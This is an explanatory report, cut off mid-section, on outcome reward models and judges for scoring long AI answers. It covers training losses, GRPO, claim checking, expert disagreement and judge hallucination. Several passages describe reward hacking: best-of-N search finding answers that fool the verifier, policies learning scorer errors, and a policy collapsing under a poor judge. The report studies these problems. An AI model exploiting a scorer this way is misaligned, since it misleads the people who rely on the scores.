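# Outcome reward models for long-form generation: why their scores are hard to verify, and how they hallucinate and drift

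## What is an outcome reward model, and how is it used on long answers?

An outcome reward model is a program that reads a finished answer from a language model and returns one score for the whole answer. Developers use these scores to train language models and to choose among several answers to the same question. The method began with school mathematics problems, whose known solutions let anyone check a score. Developers have since applied it to essays, research reports and long explanations, which have no answer key.

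Training with a score is a form of reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a batch of prompts, and a scorer rates each one. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters to make highly rated answers more probable and poorly rated ones less probable. This loop can repeat for thousands or even millions of batches (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Most set-ups also keep a frozen copy of the policy from before training and subtract a penalty when the policy being trained strays too far from it. The score is the only information about quality in the loop, so the policy learns the score's errors too.

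### The original model predicted a correct final answer

The design goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI. They collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to write solutions, sampled 100 for each training problem, and labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, which they called a verifier, on those labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier ranked highest. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one.

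The verifier made its prediction after every token (a word or piece of a word). Cobbe and colleagues trained it with a squared-error loss and found that cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, made a negligible difference. Cross-entropy is nonetheless the form that stuck. Lambert takes his standard version from Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, who used the prediction at the final token as the score of the whole solution. If $c$ is 1 for a solution with the correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the model's estimate of the probability that it is correct, the loss at each token is

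$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\,c\log p + (1-c)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

The loss is near zero when $p$ is close to $c$, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches the wrong label.

The name came a year after the method, when Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, contrasted an "outcome-supervised" reward model with a process-supervised one, which learns from human labels on each step of the reasoning. Even in arithmetic, the outcome label is imperfect because a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning and still count as correct. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that their outcome model's predictions agreed more closely with the human labels on the steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from, but they warned that this might be specific to the dataset.

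### Why the term had to stretch

Everything above depends on the label $c$, because the cross-entropy loss can't be computed without it. An essay on the causes of the First World War is hard to label because it has no final answer to check against an answer key, and it can be right on nine points and wrong on the tenth.

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests models that score long answers, and the better answers in it average about 3,200 tokens. For the 458 mathematics items, a rule could sort answers into correct and incorrect. No such rule was available for question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat and writing, so GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each instruction and scored the answers against them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the resulting preferences. The labels for these tasks therefore reflect agreement between two language models,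 not whether a number is correct.

As a result, the term is now used more loosely. Lambert reserves "outcome reward model" for models that predict correctness, and he notes that the literature has not been consistent even about that. He would call most models that score long answers simply "reward models". From here on, this report calls them outcome reward models too, because, like Cobbe's verifier, they rate the finished text and not the steps that led to it.

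### Three ways to produce the score

The scorer that takes the least compute is a fixed formula, and its output is a **heuristic score**. The formula might count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, or measure the answer's length. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trained a model on mathematics by rewarding the format and length of its solutions instead of correct answers. Anyone can recompute a heuristic score and get the same number, but the formula measures very little of the answer. For example, a sentence that copies the reference and adds the word "not" loses almost nothing on word overlap, even though it contradicts the reference.

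A **sequence classifier** is a language model with a numerical output layer in place of the usual text output. *Reward Auditor* (2025) gives the calculation as

$$r_\theta(x,y) = W \cdot h_{\text{eos}}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $h_{\text{eos}}$ the model's internal vector at the token that marks the end of the text, and $W$ a set of learned weights. A report of 3,000 tokens therefore passes through one vector on its way to one number, and no explanation comes out with it.

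Since there is no correctness label, the classifier usually learns from comparisons. Someone, either a person or another model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of pairwise choice, turns two scores into a probability that the judge prefers the first answer, and training pushes that probability up for the choices people actually made. The loss for one pair, in the form Lambert derives, is

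$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_+) - r_\theta(x,y_-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, $y_+$ for the chosen answer, $y_-$ for the rejected one, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the score. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. Suppose the classifier gives the chosen answer a 2 and the rejected answer a 1. The difference is 1, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected answer's.

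The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. A score of 4 from such a model is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt. The model is also trained on judges' preferences, and judges can prefer a well-written false answer to a correct one. Lambert adds that using the same loss on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions still produces a Bradley-Terry model, not an outcome reward model in the strict sense.

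The **generative judge** is a language model that writes its verdict as text, often after a critique. Some judges are ordinary chat models prompted to judge, and others are trained specifically for it. A judge can work pointwise, rating one answer alone, or pairwise, deciding which of two answers is better. It can also check an answer against each item in a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria usually written for one question. In claim checking, it splits the answer into single factual claims and tests each against retrieved evidence.

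*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes prompts for judging long research reports in three formats, each of which gives the judge a different task. In the first, the judge gives the whole report a single score from 0 to 10. In the second, it scores the report on only one criterion at a time, and a weighted sum combines the scores. In the third, it compares two reports on the same question, and a report's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Both numerical prompts forbid any explanation, so a score of 7.5 comes with no reason for the 2.5-point deduction.

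A training loop can use any of these scorers interchangeably. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) compares all of them on open-ended instructions: its own score computed against a reference answer, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, and checklist scoring by GPT-4o-mini. It also tests random numbers between 0 and 1 as a reward, which the optimiser can use in the same way.

### Choosing with the score, and training on it

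Best-of-N means generating or collecting $N$ answers and keeping the one that the scorer ranks highest. The policy does not change. Cobbe's system, with its 100 solutions, was a best-of-100. With the 6-billion-parameter verifier, results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then started to decline. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a wider search eventually finds solutions that fool the verifier. They could see the decline because they had the answer key. With essays, the decline would not have been visible in the scores, because the top score would have kept rising.

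Researchers also use best-of-N to test the scorer. Lightman and colleagues let the reward model pick one solution per problem and counted how often the pick was correct. For most of their categories, Huang and colleagues count a scorer as right only when it ranks the better answer above three worse ones.

For training, a common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to one question and the scorer returns $r_1,\dots,r_G$. Each answer's advantage, the quantity that decides how hard the optimiser pushes and in which direction, is its distance from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

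$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Every token in the answer receives the same advantage. In *DeepSeekMath*, each question had 64 sampled answers of at most 1,024 tokens. If a report several times that length scores above its group's average, training reinforces an invented citation in it as much as the sound paragraphs around it.

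*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping the division, on the ground that it biases the optimisation, and called the result Dr. GRPO (the change also removes a correction for answer length):

$$\tilde{A}_i = r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the handling of the standard deviation as the distinction that changes what the training optimises. Suppose four essays score 6, 7, 7 and 8, with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. Their advantages are −1, 0, 0 and 1 if we only subtract the mean, and about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41 if we also divide by the standard deviation. If the judge instead scores the essays almost equally, at 7.0, 7.1, 7.1 and 7.2, the advantages without division shrink to −0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1, while those with division stay the same.

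For mathematics, dividing by the standard deviation of the scores involves a trade-off. Lambert explains that the division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, but removing it weakens the signal from hard problems that only one or two answers solve. For essays, a gap of 0.1 may be only noise in the judge's scores, and the division gives that noise as much influence on training as a gap of a whole point.

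### Reliability, validity and three kinds of drift

A scorer can be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent scores, without being valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, a kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high is reliable but not valid, and averaging repeated weighings won't correct it. Averaging would largely correct a scale whose readings vary by 50 grams in either direction. Similarly, a reward for word count is perfectly reliable but nearly worthless as a measure of truth, so showing that a score is repeatable doesn't show that it measures quality.

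Score drift is a change in the score given to equal quality, and people use the phrase for three separate things.

*Run-to-run variation* is a difference between scores when the same scorer rates the same answer again under the same settings. Generative judges are prone to it because they normally pick each token partly at random. Lambert mentions the common remedy of setting the sampling temperature to 0, which makes the model always choose the most probable next token. This reduces the variation but doesn't guarantee identical scores. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* reports that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, can give different outputs for the same input at temperature 0 when the number of inputs it processes together changes.

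*Drift across prompts and versions* happens when someone rewords the judge's instructions or a provider replaces the model behind them. Even if each version scores consistently, a 7 from the old judge may not mean the same quality as a 7 from the new one.

*Drift over training* can occur even when the scorer never changes, because after enough updates the policy writes text unlike anything the scorer learned from. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may no longer suffice for the current policy, and tries retraining it as training goes on, using fresh samples mixed with 10% of earlier data. How much this matters seems to depend on the case. Uesato and colleagues kept their reward model fixed when they started from a policy fine-tuned on worked solutions, because retraining had made no significant difference in preliminary experiments. Their problems had whole-number answers, so counting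 errors would have revealed whether the scorer had become unreliable. When the average score of long reports rises during training, the scores alone cannot show whether the reports have improved or the scorer is giving higher scores to reports of the same quality.

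## Why can a long answer not be checked like a mathematical one?

A program can check a short answer against a stored one. *SearchArt* (2026), a technical report from Huawei on training a model to search the web, describes a reward that tries this first. Its rules test whether the model's answer matches the reference exactly, whether their numbers agree, or whether two lists contain the same items. An answer that passes scores 1. When the rules are inconclusive, for instance because the model wrote "NYC" where the reference has "New York City" or replied in another language, a language model compares the two texts and returns a number between 0 and 1. *SearchArt* keeps this judge as a fallback because it handles paraphrase but has "lower reward stability" than the rules.

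Even the fallback judge uses a reference answer, and it decides questions that have definite answers, such as whether "NYC" means New York City. A long report on whether rent control works has no such reference, so neither the rules nor the fallback can run as designed. Someone would first have to decide what a good report contains, and other readers would have to agree.

### A human answer is not an answer key

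Many long-form question datasets include human-written answers. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields to choose between a highly upvoted Reddit answer and one by GPT-3. Averaged over the fields, the experts preferred GPT-3's answer 61.8% of the time. The figure was 90% in economics and in law but only 24% in history, where the human answers were longest. A scorer that rewarded similarity to the Reddit answer would often have marked down the answer the experts preferred, even though GPT-3 is a weak model by current standards.

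The experts also wrote a paragraph justifying each choice, and they judged answers better for many different reasons. One question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. The expert chose an answer that covered hormones and the environment over one that gave a single theory, but noted that both left out genetics. The preference alone would not have shown that the chosen answer was also incomplete.

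Xu and colleagues compared 50 of these justifications with 50 that crowdworkers had written for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy almost twice as often (36 times against 20) and based their choice on completeness twice as often (12 against 6). The crowdworkers more often relied on conciseness and specific detail, which a reader can judge without knowing the subject. The two groups saw different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

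### Experts disagree about which answer is better

Researchers noticed early that long answers are hard for people to rate. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) reports interviews with annotators, most of them computer science graduate students, who spent about two minutes on each pair of answers. They often didn't know the topic, and they struggled when part of an answer was correct and the rest contradicted or repeated it.

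More expertise and more time don't eliminate disagreement between judges. The experts in Xu's study spent 15 to 30 minutes per question, and their agreement ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Xu and colleagues argue that experts can disagree without any of them judging badly, because how much weight to give each property of an answer is subjective.

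The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik et al., 2026), in which five experts, four with doctorates, ranked AI-written research reports on computer science questions. They read three reports at a time, which took 45 to 50 minutes, and could declare ties. Two experts judged each set, and they agreed on 55.0% of more than 600 pairs of reports. Two people picking at random between "first", "second" and "tie" would agree on about a third.

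Some of these disagreements are mild, because one expert declared a tie and the other did not. Hwang and colleagues say that agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases earn half credit. That figure is hard to reconcile with the rule, because half credit for every disagreement would raise agreement from 55.0% to only 77.5%, so the 55.0% figure is safer to use.

In a smaller follow-up, the experts also rated each report separately for relevance, coverage and citations. Their overall preferences followed different criteria. The preferences of one expert, under the pseudonym FancyFox, most closely matched that expert's ratings for relevance and coverage, while WoolyCat gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Averaging their preferences would produce a standard that neither expert holds.

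Experts agreed much more often when Hwang and colleagues restricted the comparison to three systems of clearly different quality. This is a problem for training with GRPO, which compares several answers that one model wrote to the same question, because those answers will tend to be close in quality. Training also requires a score for each answer, but in this study the automatic scores tracked the experts' rankings of individual reports less well than their rankings of whole systems (correlations of 0.25 and 0.40).

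Long medical answers seem no easier to judge. *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024) found slight to fair agreement among annotators on the first two batches of answers and less on the last two. They disagreed most often about whether either answer was better.

The annotators for *LFQA-E* (2024) agreed more closely, with a Cohen's kappa (a similar measure, for two raters) of about 0.65. They had practised on 35 examples until they reached 90% consistency. They also had a reference answer, from which they extracted the key information before looking for it in the two candidates. They agreed partly because whoever chose the reference had already made the difficult judgement about what belongs in a good answer.

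When two long answers are similar in quality, the label that an outcome reward model learns from may depend on which expert judged them.

### Counting shared words

One way to avoid human judgement is to compute the overlap between an answer and a reference text. ROUGE-L, a common formula for this, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words, the answer has $m$ and the reference has $n$, then

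$$P=\frac{L}{m}, \qquad R=\frac{L}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference is "The drug lowers blood pressure in most adults". The answer "The drug never lowers blood pressure in most adults" is false, but it scores 0.94 because it contains all eight words of the reference in order and adds only one. "Grown patients who take it usually see their hypertension ease" is a fair paraphrase, but it scores 0 because it shares no word with the reference.

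Extra length can also lower the score. A 600-word answer that contains every word of a 60-word reference, in order, has $R=1$ but $P=0.1$, so it scores 0.18. It gets that score whether the other 540 words are padding or a better explanation than the reference gives.

Overlap fails worse on some questions than on others. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of correctness and informativeness for 2,079 answers by seven language models. They measured how closely various automatic scores ranked the answers in the same order as the human ratings, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

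On factual questions written from Wikipedia pages, ROUGE-L reached 0.44 to 0.75, depending on which model had written the answers. It beat a GPT-4 judge with detailed criteria on answers from all seven models. On open questions from Yahoo! Answers, ROUGE-L fell to between −0.14 and 0.29, while the judge reached 0.55 to 0.84. Word overlap thus works tolerably on questions with a narrow expected answer, which come closest to having an answer key.

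BERTScore is meant to handle synonyms by comparing a language model's internal vectors for the words instead of the words themselves. Liang, Li and colleagues, in *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show a case where it does worse than ROUGE-L. The instruction asked for a 66-word appeal to save the television series *The Exorcist*. One model wrote 688 words explaining that a work of fiction can't be saved by petition, and a human rated this 1 out of 5. Another wrote a 58-word appeal and got a 4. ROUGE-L narrowly ranked the better answer higher, with 0.08 against 0.06, but BERTScore ranked it lower, with 0.80 against 0.82.

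This is only one example, but broader evidence is consistent with it. Xu and colleagues tested 12 automatic scores, and none reliably predicted which answer their experts would prefer, although a few showed promise for narrower properties such as coherence.

### Checking one claim at a time

People agree much more often about small questions. In *VeriScore*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) asked three annotators whether search results supported individual factual claims. The annotators were unanimous on 82% of the 50 claims that all three judged. Claim checking tries to use this agreement by replacing one large question about an answer with many small ones. FActScore (2023) established the approach for biographies, SAFE (2024) extended it, and VeriScore revised it. All three methods extract claims from the answer, retrieve evidence, verify each claim and combine the verdicts into a score.

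To extract claims, FActScore splits the whole text into "atomic" facts, short statements with one piece of information each. It leaves pronouns as they are, so the biography of an actor can yield "His notable film credits include The Game", which is a poor search query because it doesn't name the actor. SAFE keeps FActScore's instructions for splitting and adds two steps. A model first rewrites claims that contain vague references, then decides which claims are relevant enough to check. According to Song and colleagues, the relevance check discards some claims that could have been verified, and SAFE splits the text too finely. From one sentence about a museum, it extracted four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place."

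VeriScore drops both extra steps. It works through the text one sentence at a time and shows the extracting model up to three sentences before and one after, so that the model can resolve pronouns as it extracts claims. More importantly, it extracts only verifiable claims, each of which describes a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, such as "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California". It skips comparisons like "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape", which comes from an answer about plant pigments. SAFE extracts such comparisons, and the answer then loses points for them.

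Three raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. The test was somewhat biased towards VeriScore, because Song and colleagues had run SAFE without its relevance check to save time and money, and had told the raters to prefer lists with little unverifiable content.

To retrieve evidence for a claim, FActScore searches Wikipedia, while SAFE and VeriScore use Google Search. VeriScore uses the claim as the query and keeps up to ten results, each with a title, link and short excerpt. When annotators checked such results, even the top one supported or contradicted the claim only 35.6% of the time.

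In the verification step, a language model compares the claim with the evidence. VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it, so a claim that names the right founder but gives the wrong year is unsupported. All other claims also count as unsupported, whether the evidence contradicts them or is inconclusive.

**Aggregate.** The simplest score is the share of claims that the evidence supports. An answer could get full marks on it with one safe sentence, so SAFE introduced a second term for the number of supported claims, and VeriScore adopted it. With $|C|$ extracted claims, of which $S$ are supported, and a target of $K$,

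$$P=\frac{S}{|C|}, \qquad R_K=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

and the score is 0 if $S=0$. VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims in the answers to that kind of question. If $K$ is 20, an answer with 24 supported claims out of 30 scores 0.89. An answer with four claims, all of them supported, scores 0.33.

### What the claims leave out

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Song and colleagues had annotators label 320 claims by hand. The search results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and were inconclusive for the other 135. So the evidence was inconclusive for about 94% of the claims that VeriScore would mark as unsupported. Some of the inconclusive claims were too vague to look up, such as one that referred to "a systematic review" without identifying it. For others, no source confirmed the link between two parts of the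 claim.

Other sentences yield no claims. VeriScore extracted roughly 1.7 to 1.9 claims per sentence from fact-seeking answers to Reddit questions, but only 0.03 per sentence from short stories averaging 34 sentences, or about one claim per story. This is the right behaviour for a factuality score, but it means there is almost nothing for it to measure in creative writing.

Essays can be checked only in part. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. A checker can confirm that the impeachment took place, but whether it set that precedent is a matter of interpretation, and the sentence loses its point if the checker breaks it up. The argument of a history essay usually rests on such sentences.

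**Omissions** are harder still. The term $R_K$ counts supported claims without asking whether they are the ones a reader needs. A report on a drug could list twenty true facts about the manufacturer, say nothing about side effects, and still reach $R_K=1$. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, define the quantity one would actually want:

$$\text{Recall}^*(q,y)=\frac{\text{facts from } F^*(q) \text{ that appear in } y}{\text{all facts in } F^*(q)}$$

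Here $y$ is the answer and $F^*(q)$ is the set of all correct facts that a good answer to question $q$ should contain. This set is latent, meaning that nobody can observe it, so there is no answer key to check $y$ against.

One practical substitute is a checklist. To build it, researchers sample eight answers from the untrained model, keep the claims that Wikipedia supports, and remove duplicates and unimportant items. The checklist therefore can't include an important fact that is missing from all eight answers.

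Extracting claims from a report discards most of the information about its coherence. Shuffling the report's paragraphs would hardly change the list of claims or the score. Li and colleagues acknowledge this by including a separate term for readability, coherence and following instructions in their formula for an ideal score. In their training reward, a sequence classifier with 1 billion parameters supplies most of that term, so this part of quality again depends on a learned score that can't be checked against an answer key.

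Whether a paragraph is on topic often has no firm answer. Hwang and colleagues noticed in a first look at research reports that the systems went off topic more often than they made things up. Because a true paragraph about the wrong subject raises a factuality score, their benchmark has a judge flag each paragraph that doesn't address the question. When experts later reviewed the cases in which the judge had disagreed with them, they stood by their original verdict only 15 to 17% of the time. Otherwise they either switched to the judge's answer or accepted it as a reasonable alternative.

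### What it costs to check

A computer can compare two numbers almost instantly, but checking claims takes several language model calls and a search for every claim. When Li and colleagues ran the steps one after another on 50 answers, FActScore took an average of 198 seconds per answer and VeriScore took 235. VeriScore made fewer searches (33 against 52), presumably because it extracts fewer claims, but it used about 336,000 input tokens per answer, six times as many as FActScore. SAFE seems to be even slower. Song and colleagues report that it takes 35 minutes to check 100 claims with GPT-4 when nothing runs in parallel, and they attribute much of that time to the rewriting and relevance steps.

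Parallel processing cuts the waiting time to about 11 seconds per answer for both FActScore and VeriScore, but it doesn't reduce the number of searches. In Li's set-up, each training batch has 64 questions with eight answers each, or 512 answers to score. At 52 searches per answer, FActScore would make more than 26,000 searches per batch. Li and colleagues put its scoring time at 1,056 seconds per training step, nearly 18 minutes, against 127 seconds for their own reward, which doesn't search during training. They also mention rate limits and unstable connections, which matter when a run has hundreds of steps.

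### How errors in the verdicts add up

Suppose that an answer contains 50 claims, that the checker gets each verdict right with probability 0.95, and that its errors are independent. The probability that all 50 verdicts are right is

$$0.95^{50}\approx 0.077$$

or about 7.7%. On average, 2.5 verdicts per answer will be wrong. For a 90% chance of a faultless check, the checker would have to be right about 99.8% of the time on each claim. Real errors are not independent, since one missing source can sink several claims at once. Faultless checks would then be more common than 7.7%, but the errors would also bunch together in particular answers.

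A score doesn't need every verdict to be right, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. How well they cancel depends on the kinds of error. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of true claims and also accepts 20% of false ones. If a fraction $t$ of an answer's claims is true, the expected measured fraction is

$$m = 0.95\,t + 0.20\,(1-t) = 0.20 + 0.75\,t$$

If a checker accepts 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones, an answer that is 90% true scores 87.5%, and one that is 50% true scores 57.5%. The 40-point gap between them shrinks to 30. At these rates, every answer that is less than 80% true scores too high. Checking more claims does not help, because the error comes from the checker's mistakes and not from the sample size.

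The two answers do stay in the same order, and anyone who knew both rates could invert the formula to recover $t$. But the rates come from comparing the checker's verdicts with human ones, and they may differ between subjects. Suppose one answer covers an obscure topic, where the search confirms only 70% of true claims and the checker still accepts 20% of false ones. If 90% of the answer's claims are true, it scores 65%. A second answer covers well-documented facts, where the original rates apply, and only 70% of its claims are true. It scores 72.5%, so the less accurate answer gets the higher score.

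## How does a scoring model hallucinate?

A scoring model hallucinates when it relies on a fact, an error or a piece of evidence that does not exist. It may accept an invented claim because, like the model that wrote the answer, it lacks the correct fact. It may deduct points for an error that the answer doesn't contain. It may also reach the right verdict but give reasons that don't support it. Nearly all the evidence comes from generative judges, because researchers can read their critiques. A sequence classifier may make the same mistakes, but it returns only a number, which doesn't show which mistake it made.

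### Accepting a false answer

A user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it couldn't determine the cost from them, though one gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) showed this answer to a language model judge three times without the passages, and the judge found no error in any run. When they added the passages, the same judge flagged the answer and cited the price range.

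Nothing in the wording of the answer shows that it is false. The answer is fluent and declines to guess, as a good assistant should when information is missing.

Kumar and colleagues, at the company Hosho, tested whether a more capable judge needs the source less. They gave three judges 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but scored about the same. Part of the gap between the scores with and without the document comes from the task itself, since a claim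 can be true and still lack support in one particular document.

Checking an answer for internal contradictions does not replace checking it against the source. When Kumar and colleagues added a contradiction detector to a judge without the source, the share of human-marked errors it found fell from 65% to 30%. Most of those errors contradicted the retrieved passages but were consistent with the rest of the answer. A long report can likewise be wrong throughout without contradicting itself.

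### Reporting an error that is not there

OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) described invented errors in code reviews written by language models. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which used groups of language model agents to look for security flaws in software, reported a more extreme case. More than 80 agents unanimously endorsed a report of a cryptographic flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, although some of them were assigned to refute such reports. A single empirical test showed that the flaw did not exist. Agreement among many judges is therefore weak evidence when they share a misconception, and there is rarely a test for an essay that could correct them.

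*A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of 15 correct database queries. DeepSeek-R1 70B called 47% of them defective, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33%, o1-preview 7% and o3-mini none. With so few queries, the differences between the models were not statistically significant.

Kumar and colleagues tested larger samples of prose. On news summaries, a judge flagged 80% of the correct sentences as errors when it couldn't see the article, and 31% when it could. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers ran the judge three times and counted a complaint if it appeared in any run. On the 1,100 labelled claims they used a majority vote instead, and false alarms fell from 43% to 15% when the judge could see the document.

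Seeing the question may make a judge more likely to invent errors in an answer. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge correct short answers to factual questions. It flagged 20% of them when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it also saw the question. They suspect that the question led the judge to generate the answer it expected and grade the given answer against it. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism.

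A human-written reference can cause the same problem. When Kumar and colleagues put a correct reference summary next to the news article, false alarms rose from 31% back to 70%. A good summary may include facts that the reference leaves out, and the judge apparently flagged those facts as unsupported even though they were in the article. On questions with one correct answer, however, a judge given the reference answer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919, compared with 0.852 for a judge given the supporting text. A reference helps when it contains the only acceptable answer, but essay questions have no single acceptable answer.

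Invented errors do damage when a system acts on them. In another experiment, language models wrote 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length or format. A judge that saw only the responses listed their faults, and the models revised accordingly. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When the models were told to revise without a critique, the share rose to 87%. The judge's reports led the models to break 331 requirements they had previously met, 185 of which the judge had wrongly reported as violated.

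Hiding the whole instruction from a judge is artificial. In a follow-up, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the user's request with only the detailed requirements removed, and the share still fell by 8 points. This condition resembles a common set-up in which the requirements are in a system prompt that the judge never receives.

The study recorded 83 testable predictions before running its experiments, but only 32 of the 81 it tested met the thresholds it had set, and outsiders cannot yet verify when the predictions were written. Still, showing a judge the source has a large benefit on the labelled claims, and the benefit appeared in all eleven datasets from which the claims came.

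### Giving reasons that do not support the verdict

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a presentation went terribly. One reply is kind and offers practical advice in a bulleted list. The other lectures the user about the amygdala. A judge prefers the first reply because of its bullet points. The judge chose the better reply, but its reason would equally favor a cruel reply with bullet points.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *R-Align* to explain what they call spurious correctness. They measured it on three collections of paired answers with known preferences: HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference. Gemini 3 Pro first wrote a reference explanation for each preference. For HelpSteer3, it combined the comments of several human annotators. The other two collections had no such comments, so Gemini received the preferred answer and justified it.

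Gemini 3 Pro then compared each judge's critique with the reference explanation. It picked out the decisive factors in the reference, such as a factual error or a safety problem, and checked whether the critique named them. If the verdict was right but the critique missed those factors, the verdict counted as spuriously correct. The rate is

$$\text{S-Corr}=\frac{\text{correct verdicts with a mismatched critique}}{\text{all correct verdicts}}$$

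| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

RRM-32B, a model trained specifically to judge, and Qwen3-14B, a general model, gave about equally accurate verdicts on HelpSteer3 (74.7% and 74.1%). But RRM-32B combined a correct verdict with a matching critique on only 30.6% of pairs, compared with 44.5% for Qwen3-14B.

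Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest rates in the table, but it also wrote the reference explanations and marked the critiques, so it was in effect grading itself. Lai and colleagues report that they validated its marking against human annotators. GPT-5-thinking, from another company, also has low rates, which suggests that the measure captures more than resemblance to Gemini. But a preference can have several good reasons, and a critique that gives a valid reason missing from the reference would count as spurious. Lai and colleagues reply that strong models tend to converge on the reference explanation. That is some evidence for a common reason, although strong models may also share habits of explanation that human readers do not.

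When Lai and colleagues trained a policy with each judge, the reward rose steadily both times. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Across the judges they compared, a policy's average test performance correlated at 0.95 with the share of HelpSteer3 pairs on which its judge got both the verdict and the reason right, but at 0.37 with verdict accuracy alone. The comparison included only a handful of judges, some of which Lai and colleagues had trained to match reference explanations, so it can't establish that bad reasons caused the collapse.

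### Comparing the judge's reasons with human ones

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares a judge model's reasons with those of human experts. The researchers used GPT-5 to split each expert's written explanation into separate reasons, removing repetition and general remarks, and kept the examples with three to seven reasons. The judge lists its own five most important reasons before giving a verdict. Another language model then compares the two lists and scores each possible match from 0 to 1.

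Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason. Otherwise a vague remark such as "B follows the instructions better" might match everything on the human list. If $S_k$ is the highest total score that any such one-to-one matching achieves on example $k$, and $h_k$ is the number of human reasons, then over $N$ examples

$$\text{rationale consistency}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{h_k}$$

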